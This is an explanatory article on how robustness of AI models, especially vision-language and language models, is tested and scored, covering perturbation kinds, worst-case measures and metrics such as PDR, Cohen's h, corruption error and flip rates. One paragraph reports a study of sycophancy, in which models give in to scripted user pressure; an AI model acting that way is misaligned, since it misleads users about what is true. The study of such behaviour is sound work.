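# Measuring how robust AI models are to contradictory and anomalous inputs

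## What a robustness test changes, compares and scores

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps working when its inputs or its surroundings change. A robustness test measures a small, well-defined part of that. The tester takes an input that the model normally handles, alters it in a known way, and compares the model's performance on the two versions.

Ordinary test scores cannot provide this information, because the test data usually resemble the training data. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness, describes a system for grading diabetic eye disease that matched certified ophthalmologists during its development. In a field study in Thailand, the system could not grade many of the images because they were taken in poor lighting.

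*Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, defines robustness as a measure of the difference between $E(S)$ and $E(\delta(S))$, where $E(S)$ is the correctness of a system $S$ and $\delta(S)$ is the same system after a perturbation of its data, its learning program or its software framework. Freiesleben and Grote would also specify which property should stay stable, what changes, how far the change may go, and how much instability is tolerable. The tolerance depends on the use, and they would accept much less instability in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

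### The parts of a test

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Suppose its input is a photo of a dog, standing side-on with all its legs in view, and the question "How many legs?" The unaltered photo and question are the clean input, and the model's score on many such inputs is the reference.

A perturbation is a controlled change to the clean input. It follows a rule that the tester can apply to every other photo in the set, such as "blur it", and it has a severity, or strength, usually at a few ordered levels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the validation photos of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The types include noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, and each comes at five severities, which makes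 75 altered versions of the set.

The tester also has to decide what response to expect. If the image of the dog is mildly blurred, the expected answer is still "four". The tester then calculates a score by subtracting the accuracy in one condition from the accuracy in the other, or by dividing one by the other.

A severity level describes how much the input changed, not how much useful evidence the change destroyed. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave VLMs an image and a text passage that supported different answers, then blurred the image in steps from 2 to 32 pixels. On scanned documents, the mildest blur switched Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from the image's answer to the text's. On photographs, the same model shifted gradually. This is probably because the answer in a document depends on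 fine detail, which even a slight blur wipes out. Testing at a single severity level can therefore mislead. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) recommends a robustness curve, which plots performance against perturbation size and shows whether performance declines slowly or collapses at some point.

### Three kinds of perturbation

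Blurring the photo of the dog is a meaning-preserving perturbation because it doesn't change the correct answer. So is adding a typo to the question or paraphrasing it. But a perturbation preserves meaning only up to a certain severity. Once the blur merges the legs into a single smear, nobody could count them from the photo, and a model that still answers "four" is relying on general knowledge about dogs.

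Adding a fifth leg to the dog in the photo changes the correct answer to five, which conflicts with the model's prior, meaning what the model expects from training (here, that dogs have four legs). This is a contradictory perturbation. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same test in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They used an image generator to draw side views of well-known animals and then add one leg to each, and they discarded by hand the pictures in which the extra leg was unclear. That left 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. Five leading VLMs of the time averaged 2.50% accuracy on the mammals when asked "How many legs does this animal have?". The same models had scored 100% on a sample of 66 unaltered pictures from across the benchmark. This check matters because an edit contradicts a prior only if the model has one. *HoloCount* (2026) describes a general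 method for making such images, which starts from triplets of an object, a part and the usual count, such as dog/legs/4, and typically raises or lowers the count by one to three. People then keep only the pictures in which the new count is unmistakable.

An input can also contradict itself, as when an image shows a dog with four legs and the caption says it has three. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) classes this as an attribute conflict, in which the image and text give the same object different properties. The paper's other classes are text that mentions an object missing from the image, and text that puts the objects in a different relationship. The expected response is less obvious for a contradiction than for the fifth leg. Barua and colleagues treat neither source as correct and measure which one the model follows. The prompts in *How Do Vision-Language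 Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) instead name the source that the model should report. Adding a caption that gives only the dog's name preserves the meaning, because the caption contradicts nothing.

The last kind of change, an anomalous perturbation, makes the input rare or abnormal relative to the inputs the model normally receives. An example is a photo of the dog taken from the ground, looking up between its paws. Nothing in the picture contradicts the fact that the dog has four legs, but few photos of dogs look like that. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, with no background, so that only the rotation could explain a change in score. People and models chose between two names for each object. Five networks built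 purely for vision were close to perfect on the upright objects, but the best of them fell to 70.1% on the rotated ones. People with unlimited time scored 98.9%, and one VLM, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 97.7%, so the weakness was not universal even among the models of 2024.

Robots face the same difficulty when somebody moves a camera. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. On the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, changing the viewpoint cut success rates from over 90% to below 30%.

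Contradictory and anomalous inputs overlap only partly. The dog seen from below is rare but doesn't contradict anything, while wrong captions contradict their pictures but are common. A five-legged dog both contradicts the prior and is very rare, and Vo and colleagues call their images counterfactual and the altered details anomalous. A model that answers wrongly about such a picture may have relied on its prior or been confused by the strange image. The wrong answers help to separate these explanations, since a model that was merely confused should give counts that are too high as well as too low. Across all the tasks of Vo and colleagues, 75.70% of the answers matched the one that common knowledge would suggest, which points to the prior.

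The editing operation also doesn't determine what kind of change a test makes. Blur usually removes evidence and makes a task harder, but it had the opposite effect on accuracy in *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026). When images with an edited count were blurred everywhere except the counted parts, accuracy rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points across 16 VLMs. The blur made the animal harder to recognise, so its usual number of legs apparently influenced the answers less.

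A broader idea than the anomalous input is the out-of-distribution input, which comes from conditions different from those of the training data. The "distribution" is how often different inputs occur. Brown and colleagues give the example of data from a new sensor with different noise, and they use "generalization" only for good performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data. The picture of a dog from below is out-of-distribution for a model trained only on side views. It may just be uncommon for a model trained on a large share of the internet's pictures. Outsiders usually cannot tell which is the case, because they cannot inspect the training data of most large commercial models. "Anomalous" is the safer word in such cases, since it means only that the input is unusual.

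### Average case and worst case

One blurred photo gives one answer. A score has to combine the answers to many photos and many perturbations, and there are two standard ways to do it. Average-case robustness is an expectation over perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it, for corruptions, as

$$R_{\text{average}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

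Here $x$ is a clean input from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is its correct answer, $f$ is the model, and $c$ is a corruption from the set $C$. The measure is the share of corrupted inputs that the model still gets right, averaged over the corruptions, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the real world.

Worst-case robustness, which the literature often calls adversarial robustness, replaces the expectation with a minimum:

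$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \; \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

The change $\delta$ is now something added to the input, such as a faint pattern over the pixels, and its size $\|\delta\|_p$ must stay under a small budget $b$. The score is the lowest accuracy that any change within the budget can produce. As written, the same $\delta$ is applied to every input. Brown and colleagues describe a stricter practice, in which an optimization procedure searches for the worst change for each input separately. With the same budget, the exact score under this practice can never be higher, because each input gets its own worst change.

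The average and the worst case can differ widely. Suppose the tester blurs the dog photo at five levels, and the model answers "four" at the first four levels and "two" at the last. With equal weights, the average is 0.8, and the worst case over those five levels is 0. If only one blurred photo in a hundred is as bad as the last level, the average weighted by frequency rises to 0.99, while the worst case stays at 0.

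The average score suits a camera that meets ordinary weather, but it relies on real-world frequencies that testers can only estimate. The worst-case score is more useful where someone may tamper with the input. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting it even where tampering is unlikely, since it may reveal weaknesses that random changes miss. However, a weak search for the worst case misses the most harmful change and so gives too high a score, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks have often broken new defences quickly. Robey (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposes a standard between these two, which requires robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them. A model might then pass on the blurred dog if it is right for 99% of the blurs.

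Some published figures fall between the two, though not by design. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of their 96 rotated images (47%) because another vision network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, whereas EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses. The best vision network's score of 70.1% therefore underestimates its accuracy on random poses, but it is not a worst-case score either, because nobody searched for the worst angle. On the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised, the best vision network scored 82% and people were still almost perfect, so the human advantage does not depend on including the images EfficientNet got wrong.

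Both formulas also keep the correct answer $y$ fixed, so they apply as written only to perturbations that don't change the answer, such as the unusual angle. For the fifth leg, the tester has to replace $y$ with $y_c$, the correct answer after the edit. For the caption that says three, someone has to decide what $y_c$ should be before either formula can be computed.

### Why robustness is not accuracy

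Accuracy is the share of right answers under one condition, and robustness concerns how much that share, or the answers themselves, change when the condition changes. A model that answered "three" whenever it was asked how many legs a dog has would be wrong about every ordinary dog, but blurring the photos would not change its answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich define one measure of this consistency as the probability that a model gives the same answer to a slightly altered image as to the original, whether or not that answer is correct. In *BaseRSI* (2026), the base model was shown a wolf drawn with five legs, and in all ten runs it answered "four" and described a normal canine. Those were repeated runs on one picture, not perturbations, but they show that a model can be consistently wrong. If an edit adds a leg, the correct answer changes, so a model that keeps its old answer is wrong.

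A model can be inaccurate yet stable, but this does not seem to be typical, at least when the added input is an irrelevant caption. In *MoGround*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked seven open VLMs questions that could be answered from the image alone, then added an irrelevant caption and measured how often correct answers became wrong. The rate was 3.4% for InternVL3-8B, which answered 88% of the questions correctly from the image alone, and 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered 46% correctly. Each rate covers only questions that the model first answered correctly, so LLaVA-1.5-7B's higher rate is not an automatic result of its lower accuracy.

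Accurate but fragile models are easy to find. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on images edited to change the count. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, was less accurate on the ordinary images but scored higher on the edited ones, at 64.6%.

More accurate models are not necessarily more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in computer vision, with its successor ResNet-50. ResNet-50 cut the error rate on clean photos from 43.5% to 23.9% and also made fewer mistakes on corrupted photos, but its performance worsened about as much as AlexNet's between clean and corrupted photos. Brown and colleagues would prefer a model with a slightly higher error on the original test set if its errors grow slowly as the inputs change.

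Most tests still calculate robustness scores from accuracy. A score on perturbed inputs means little without the score on clean inputs. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that using accuracy to measure robustness lacks a theoretical justification, and proposes a measure based on posterior agreement, a theory of model validation.

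## Scoring perturbed performance relative to normal performance

Several formulas combine a model's accuracy on clean inputs and its accuracy on perturbed ones into a single score. These formulas can rank the same models differently.

### A worked example

Suppose two models answer the same set of four-option questions, on which random guessing would score 25%. Adding typos to the questions lowers model A's accuracy from 90% to 72% and model B's from 50% to 40%. The table compares the two models on eight scores. The last two scores require a baseline model, so assume a third model, C, whose accuracy falls from 60% to 45%.

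| Score | Model A | Model B | Does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 18 points | 10 points | B |
| Retention ratio | 0.80 | 0.80 | tie |
| Performance drop rate (PDR) | 0.20 | 0.20 | tie |
| Error growth | 2.8 times | 1.2 times | B |
| Cohen's h (size of the fall) | 0.47 | 0.20 | B |
| Retention ratio after subtracting chance | 0.72 | 0.60 | A |
| Corruption error (C = 100) | 51 | 109 | A |
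| Relative corruption error (C = 100) | 120 | 67 | B |

The rows all use the same model answers and differ only in how they define an equal loss. Two losses are equal under the absolute drop if accuracy falls by the same number of percentage points, and under the retention ratio if it falls by the same proportion. Error growth divides the new error rate by the old one (28% by 10% for A, 60% by 50% for B), so a model that starts with few errors can double them with only a small drop in accuracy.

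If a paper reports only one of these scores, its choice of formula may therefore have determined the ranking. Readers can calculate the first six rows from the two raw accuracies, and the last two if they also know the baseline's accuracies. The retention ratio alone does not distinguish A from B. Yet someone who expects typos and wants correct answers should choose A, which answers 72% of the altered questions correctly, compared with 40% for B.

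### Absolute drop and retention ratio

The absolute drop is the clean score minus the perturbed score:

$$\text{absolute drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{pert}}$$

The absolute drop in accuracy is easy to interpret. Out of every 100 questions, model A answers 18 fewer correctly when typos are added, and model B answers 10 fewer. These are net figures, since a typo can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Flip rates count the changes in each direction separately.

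The weakness of the absolute drop is that a model cannot lose more performance than it had. *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* gives an example from instance segmentation, in which a model outlines and names each object in a picture. It reports an absolute and a relative score for 17 types of corruption, and a value of 1 on either score means that the corruption did no harm. On the ADE20K image collection, GroundedSAM matched or beat Mask2Former (the version with the larger Swin-L network) on the absolute score for all 17 corruptions, but trailed it on the relative score for 13.

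Together, the two sets of scores imply that GroundedSAM had a clean score of roughly 0.18 and Mask2Former roughly 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 1. GroundedSAM's score therefore could not have dropped by more than about 0.18. The paper's supplement treats the small absolute drops of the models that had not trained on this collection as evidence of consistency, but the drops may be small largely because their clean scores were already low.

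When accuracy is very low, a model can rank above much more accurate models on robustness. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) reprints results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. To score robustness, ToRR takes the range of a model's scores across different versions of each question, averages these ranges and subtracts the average from one. On the financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness of 14 models, at 0.63, but its accuracy was 4%. The most accurate model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 47% on accuracy and 0.59 on robustness. A question that a model always gets wrong has a range of zero, so ToRR counts it as perfectly stable. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues avoid this confusion when they measure variation in their own experiments by marking the questions a model always fails separately from those it always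 answers correctly.

The retention ratio divides instead of subtracting:

$$\text{retention ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{pert}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

A relative score has no units, so researchers can use it to compare tasks that are scored in different ways. Robotics researchers compute it from success rates on physical tasks. It also accounts for the fact that a weak model's performance has less room to fall. But it gives credit for every correct answer, including lucky guesses.

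If a perturbation were so severe that both models could only guess, each would score 25%. A would then retain 25/90, or 0.28, and B would retain 0.50. B would look almost twice as robust, although neither model could do the task any longer. A model that guessed from the start would retain 1.00. The usual correction subtracts the chance score $g$ from both accuracies:

$$\text{retention above chance} = \frac{A_{\text{pert}} - g}{A_{\text{clean}} - g}$$

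A retained 47/65, or 0.72, of its above-chance performance, and B retained 15/25, or 0.60, so B lost the larger share.

The corrected ratio is unstable when the clean score is close to chance. If chance is 25%, a model that falls from 27% to 26% has a corrected ratio of 0.50, but one or two questions could account for the difference. The correction also assumes that a model without usable evidence picks each option equally often. Language models sometimes refuse to answer, or answer in a form the scoring program cannot read, and then they score below chance. Contradictory inputs cause a further problem, because a strong prior pulls the answers towards one particular mistake. The five VLMs that averaged 2.50% on five-legged mammals were not guessing, so a correction for guessing does not fit their scores.

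### Performance drop rate

The PDR is one minus the retention ratio, so it ranks models in exactly the same way when both come from the same pair of totals. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, introduced it for tests in which they altered the instructions given to a language model and left the questions alone. If $P$ is the original instruction, $P'$ the altered one, $f$ the model and $M$ the scoring function, then

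$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{(x,y)} M\big(f(P', x),\, y\big)}{\sum_{(x,y)} M\big(f(P, x),\, y\big)}$$

Both sums run over the whole dataset. Zhu and colleagues needed a unitless score because their 13 datasets covered classification, reading comprehension and translation, each with its own metric. They argued that absolute drops in performance would not be comparable across different metrics and starting scores.

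The researchers altered the instructions in seven ways. BertAttack, which replaces words with others that fit the context, was the most harmful and had an average PDR of 0.33. StressTest, which adds irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true" to the end of the instruction, averaged 0.11. The models' averages ranged from 0.08 for GPT-4 to 0.69 for Vicuna, a small open model. GPT-4's figure is probably too low. Searching for alterations that hurt GPT-4's performance would have cost too much, so the researchers reused those they had found for ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that these may transfer poorly.

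The denominator of the PDR may also have affected the results. For each type of instruction, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten versions and attacked the three that had worked best. The top scores among ten versions tend to be partly due to luck. If the clean scores in the PDR came from the same runs used to select the three versions, some of the measured drop would have occurred even with harmless changes.

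The performance drop rate (PDR) has a maximum of 1, reached when the model's score falls to zero, but no fixed minimum. A rise in score from 0.1 to 0.8 gives a PDR of −7, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that the PDR is unsuitable for typos and paraphrases, which often improve an answer by accident.

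A few large gains can therefore dominate an average. When Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna the BertAttack instructions that they had developed against another model, T5, the average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. Taken literally, this average means that the attacks more than doubled Vicuna's performance, but it mostly reflects a few failures under the original instruction. No single PDR can be above 1, so a spread this large requires at least one value below −7. In that case, the perturbed score was more than eight times the clean score, so the clean score was below 12.5%. This is well below chance, since Vicuna's tasks offered two to four options, perhaps because Vicuna did not give answers in the required form.

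A clean score of zero makes the PDR undefined. This rarely happens with a whole dataset, but Ackerman and colleagues calculate the score for each question separately, so it happens whenever the model gets the original question wrong. In one of their examples, the language model Llama 2 wrongly answers "yes" when asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. It answers correctly when the question is in block capitals, and when the question starts with a capital letter but has no question mark. It gets two of the five variants right, so calculating the PDR would require dividing 0.4 by 0.

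Researchers usually leave questions with an undefined PDR out of the average, which removes the cases in which the perturbation helped. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. After a perturbation, ten of its right answers become wrong and ten of its wrong answers become right. Its accuracy is still 50%, so the PDR for the whole dataset is 0. Calculated question by question, the PDR is 1 for the ten losses, undefined for the ten gains and 0 for the other 80 (by convention, a question that is wrong both times counts as 0). The average of the 90 defined values is 0.11, so performance appears to fall by 11% even though accuracy did not change.

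Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also calculate the PDR by question, and the formula in their appendix has the fraction upside down. It reads

$$1 - \frac{\text{score on the original}}{\text{score on the variant}}$$

although they cite Zhu and colleagues as its source. With this version, model A's fall from 90% to 72% would give −0.25 instead of 0.20, so a loss would look like a gain. Their text describes higher values as greater sensitivity, which fits the correct formula and suggests a printing error.

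The error may not have affected their results even if it was also in their code. They state that they treat every version of a question as an equally valid original, calculate each score against all of them in turn, and average. Each pair of versions therefore enters the average twice, once in each direction, so inverting the fraction swaps the two entries and leaves the average unchanged, apart from differences in how the code handles division by zero. But applying the printed formula to a test with one fixed original would give wrong numbers.

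### Cohen's h

Ackerman and colleagues propose replacing the PDR with Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions that the statistician Jacob Cohen described in 1988:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{A_{\text{pert}}} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

In this order, a negative h means a loss. Model A's h is −0.47 and Model B's is −0.20. h always lies between −π and π and is defined for every pair of scores, including scores of zero. A rise and the reverse fall have the same magnitude but opposite signs. For example, the change from 0.1 to 0.8 that was a problem for the PDR has an h of about 1.57, and the reverse change about −1.57.

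The arcsine stretches the scale near 0% and 100% because a gap of a given size is easier to distinguish from chance fluctuation there. A model's measured accuracy varies considerably from one sample of questions to the next if its true accuracy is 50%, but hardly at all if its true accuracy is 98%. On the arcsine scale, a fall from 100% to 80% is more than twice as large as one from 80% to 60%, and equal to one from 80% to about 36%.

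Cohen's h also has conventional size labels. Values from 0.2 to 0.5 are small, 0.5 to 0.8 medium and 0.8 to 1.2 large. Ackerman and colleagues consider this an advantage over the PDR, which has no such thresholds. By these labels, the losses of A and B are both small, though B's is just above 0.2.

The labels describe how detectable a difference is, not how much it matters. On four-option questions, a fall from 30% to 25% removes a model's entire advantage over guessing. The h for this fall is about −0.11, which counts as very small because the formula doesn't account for the score expected from guessing.

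The labels are also harder to interpret when researchers average h over individual questions, because a model that answers the original correctly and fails one of five variants already shows a "large" effect on that question. Ackerman and colleagues averaged h this way for seven open language models on three datasets, after dividing it by π so that it runs from −1 to 1. For Llama 3 70B on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, average accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.33. The divided h averaged −0.04, but its absolute value averaged 0.15, so gains and losses on different questions had largely cancelled out. The average absolute value doesn't distinguish small changes on many questions from complete reversals on a few. It would be 0.15 if the model failed one of five variants on half of the questions and didn't change on the rest, or if its answers reversed completely on 15% of the questions and never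 changed on the others.

Ackerman and colleagues support the new measure by noting that it correlates almost perfectly with the PDR (about 0.995) when the clean score is 1. This is almost mathematically guaranteed, because with the clean score fixed, both measures depend only on the perturbed score and get worse as it falls. They can rank models differently only when the clean scores differ, as with A and B.

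Their method of estimating uncertainty is useful whichever formula a tester uses. They repeatedly draw random samples of the questions, keeping each original together with its variants, and measure how much the average score varies. Small tests need this check. If B's two accuracies came from two separate sets of 100 questions, its drop of 10 points would have a standard error of about 7 points, so the data would be compatible with no true drop. Using the same questions in both conditions usually makes the estimate more precise, because an unusually hard question lowers both scores.

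### Corruption error and ImageNet-C

The scores so far compare a model with itself. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C also compared each model with a reference model, AlexNet, because the types of corruption differed greatly in difficulty. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassified 92.3% of images with impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels) but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. In a plain average of error rates, the hardest corruptions would have made up most of the total.

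They therefore divided each model's errors by AlexNet's. If $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, usually multiplied by 100 so that AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it made about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the corruptions.

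The mCE does not include a model's score on clean inputs, although it is often used as a robustness score. A model can therefore lower its mCE by recognising objects better, even if corruption harms it no less. In the worked example, A's corruption error is less than half of B's only because A is more accurate on clean inputs.

Hendrycks and Dietterich were aware of this and added a second measure, the relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error:

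$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The formula as printed leaves open whether to subtract the clean error once or at each of the five severities. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), has the same ambiguity. Figures in the 2019 paper's appendix resolve it. AlexNet's error was 43.5% on clean images and averaged 60.7% on JPEG-compressed images. ResNet-50's clean error was 23.9%, and its corruption error of 77 on JPEG-compressed images implies an average error of about 46.7%. Subtracting at every severity gives (46.7 − 23.9)/(60.7 − 43.5), or about 133 after multiplying by 100. Subtracting once gives about 81. The published value is 132, and rounding explains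 the small difference from 133, so the subtraction belongs inside the sum.

The relative corruption error is the model's absolute drop in accuracy divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-50's average over the 15 corruptions was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness "in itself has barely changed" between the two networks and that greater accuracy explained most of the progress on corrupted images.

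That conclusion depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. The error rates in the paper imply that AlexNet's average accuracy fell from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%. These drops are nearly equal, at about 35 and 37 points. But ResNet-50 retained 51% of its accuracy and AlexNet only 37%, which looks like clear progress. Robustness appears to have clearly declined if the measure is instead the growth in errors, which was a factor of about 2.6 for ResNet-50 and 1.8 for AlexNet.

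Some designs improved on AlexNet's relative score, meaning that corruption raised their error rates by fewer percentage points than it raised AlexNet's. DenseNet-121 had a relative mCE of 92.8, although it made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%). ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, reached 80.1 with a clean error of 21.0%.

When AlexNet loses little accuracy on a corruption, the denominator is small and the relative score can become very large. AlexNet lost only 17.2 points under JPEG compression, and the compact network SqueezeNet lost more than twice as much, so SqueezeNet's relative score on that corruption was 229. Its average over all 15 corruptions was 117.9, and would have been about 110 without JPEG. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would work for the ordinary corruption error, even a model that is always wrong. Such a model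 can't be the baseline for the relative version, because it cannot get worse and the denominator would be zero.

### Robustness curves and what averages hide

A score averaged over severities cannot show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. Suppose model D scores 88%, 86%, 84%, 50% and 42% at five increasing severities, and model E scores 78%, 74%, 70%, 66% and 62%. Both average 70%, but D does better under mild disturbances and E under severe ones. D's score also drops sharply between the third and fourth severities, while E's declines steadily.

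Such a break occurred in the segmentation study, where the accuracy of a model called ODISE dropped suddenly at the third severity of JPEG compression and of pixelation. The other models did not show this pattern. Averaging over types of corruption also hides differences. ResNet-50's relative score of 105.0 is an average that includes 62 for brightness, where it lost much less accuracy than AlexNet, and 146 for elastic distortion, where it lost much more.

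The robustness curves that Brown and colleagues recommend keep this information. Levene and Harris drew such curves for small networks on five datasets in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026). They added random noise to the numerical inputs, raising its strength from zero to one standard deviation of each input. At each strength, they repeated the test with fresh noise and estimated a level that the error would stay below 95% of the time. They divided this level by the error on clean data, so a height of 2 means the level is twice the clean error.

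An S-shaped function fitted the curves closely. The error grows slowly at first, because small input changes cause only small output changes. After a bend, which Levene and Harris call the knee, the error climbs steeply. It then levels off, since predictions that are already mostly noise cannot get much worse. The choice of severity levels therefore matters a great deal, because almost any model appears robust if all five levels lie before the bend, and good and bad models look alike if all five lie on the plateau.

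These curves show error growth relative to clean error, so they are steep for networks that start with very small errors. With noise in all the numerical inputs, the error of the network for diagnosing heart disease did not quite double at the highest strength. The error of the network for diagnosing breast cancer doubled at a strength of 0.30, and its fitted curve reaches about five times the clean error at a strength of 1. But its clean error was 0.020, compared with 0.106 for the heart disease network, and at the highest strength its error was about 0.105, close to the heart disease network's clean error. The curves alone would suggest that the breast cancer network was much worse, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose.

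Curves can also cross, as those of D and E do, and then neither model is more robust at every severity. For this situation, Levene and Harris propose an index that gives the fraction of the noise range over which one curve lies below another. They first rescale each curve to run from 0 to 1, which removes the information about how far the error rises. After this rescaling, a network that predicts cancer death rates ranks as the most robust of the five, because most of the rise in its error happens late. Yet its error had doubled at a noise strength of only 0.055, earlier than that of any other network, and its fitted curve levels off at about 240 times the clean error.

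## Measuring how often answers change

A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. In the earlier example of 100 questions, ten right answers became wrong and ten wrong answers became right, so 20 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 50%. For those 20 questions, whether a user gets the right answer can depend on a detail such as a typo.

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an IBM tool that applies 68 kinds of small change to text, one of which swaps a word for another that is easily confused with it. In tests on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this swap had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy but changed around fifty of each model's answers.

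### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the answer changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a clean input, $x_i'$ is its perturbed version, $N$ is the number of inputs, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. In the example, the flip rate is 20%. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, only that the perturbation shouldn't change them. This condition fails for an added fifth leg, which does change the correct answer.

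A flip can go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another. The drop in accuracy is the share of answers that flip from right to wrong minus the share that flip from wrong to right, so the flip rate is always at least as large as the drop and may be much larger. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one type of perturbation changed about 19.5% of the answers from both Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, but their accuracy fell by 6 and 8 points, respectively.

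The paper concludes that GPT-4.1-Nano lost more correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B more often switched between wrong ones. The published flip rates and accuracy drops alone don't establish that, because they could be the same even if neither model ever switched between wrong answers. In that case, Qwen2.5-7B would have changed 12.75% of its answers from correct to wrong and 6.75% from wrong to correct, while GPT-4.1-Nano would have changed 13.75% and 5.75%. Papers should therefore report the three kinds of flip separately.

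A single flip rate is especially misleading when the perturbation is an objection from the user. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that it counts a model that corrects its mistake the same as a model that gives in to pressure. They replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven leading models, in which a scripted user reply followed the model's answer. Some replies asserted the opposite answer, and others only questioned the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of reply were almost unrelated.

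Papers also use the term "flip" for different quantities. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only changes from right to wrong, in 677 pairs of school maths problems that differ in names or number formats. By this definition, the flip rate in the opening example is 10%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich call the share of changed answers the "flip probability" and reserve "flip rate" for that share divided by AlexNet's. If AlexNet changed 40% of its answers, a model that changed 20% would have a flip rate of 0.5. They measured both on ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C in which each photo becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In one kind of sequence, the photo slides sideways one pixel at a time.

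For most of these sequences they compared each frame with the one before it, but for random noise they compared each frame with the clean photo. Comparing neighbouring frames detects erratic answers, while comparing with the clean photo detects lasting changes. Suppose a model changes its answer once, halfway through a sequence of 31 frames, and then keeps the new answer. Only one of the 30 comparisons between neighbouring frames shows a change, or about 3%, but the answers for half of the later frames differ from the answer for the first.

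A flip rate can also describe a single prediction. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) estimate the probability that a realistic disturbance, such as a measurement error, would change one particular output. In their example, an insurer whose model rejects an applicant may want to show, if the applicant objects, that slightly different data would have led to the same decision, whether or not the decision was right. The method draws many random disturbances and counts how often the output changes, so it suits only models with few input variables.

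Free-form answers need a different test for change, because two answers can differ in wording and still be equally good. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues, 2025) studies the translation of programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Java. It compares measured properties of the output, such as whether the Java code can be parsed, and treats an exact match as a special case that is usually too strict.

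### Agreement across many versions

With more than one perturbed version of each question, the tester can ask whether all the answers agree. Strict agreement is the share of questions on which they do:

$$\text{strict agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_{i1}) = f(x_{i2}) = \dots = f(x_{iK})\big]$$

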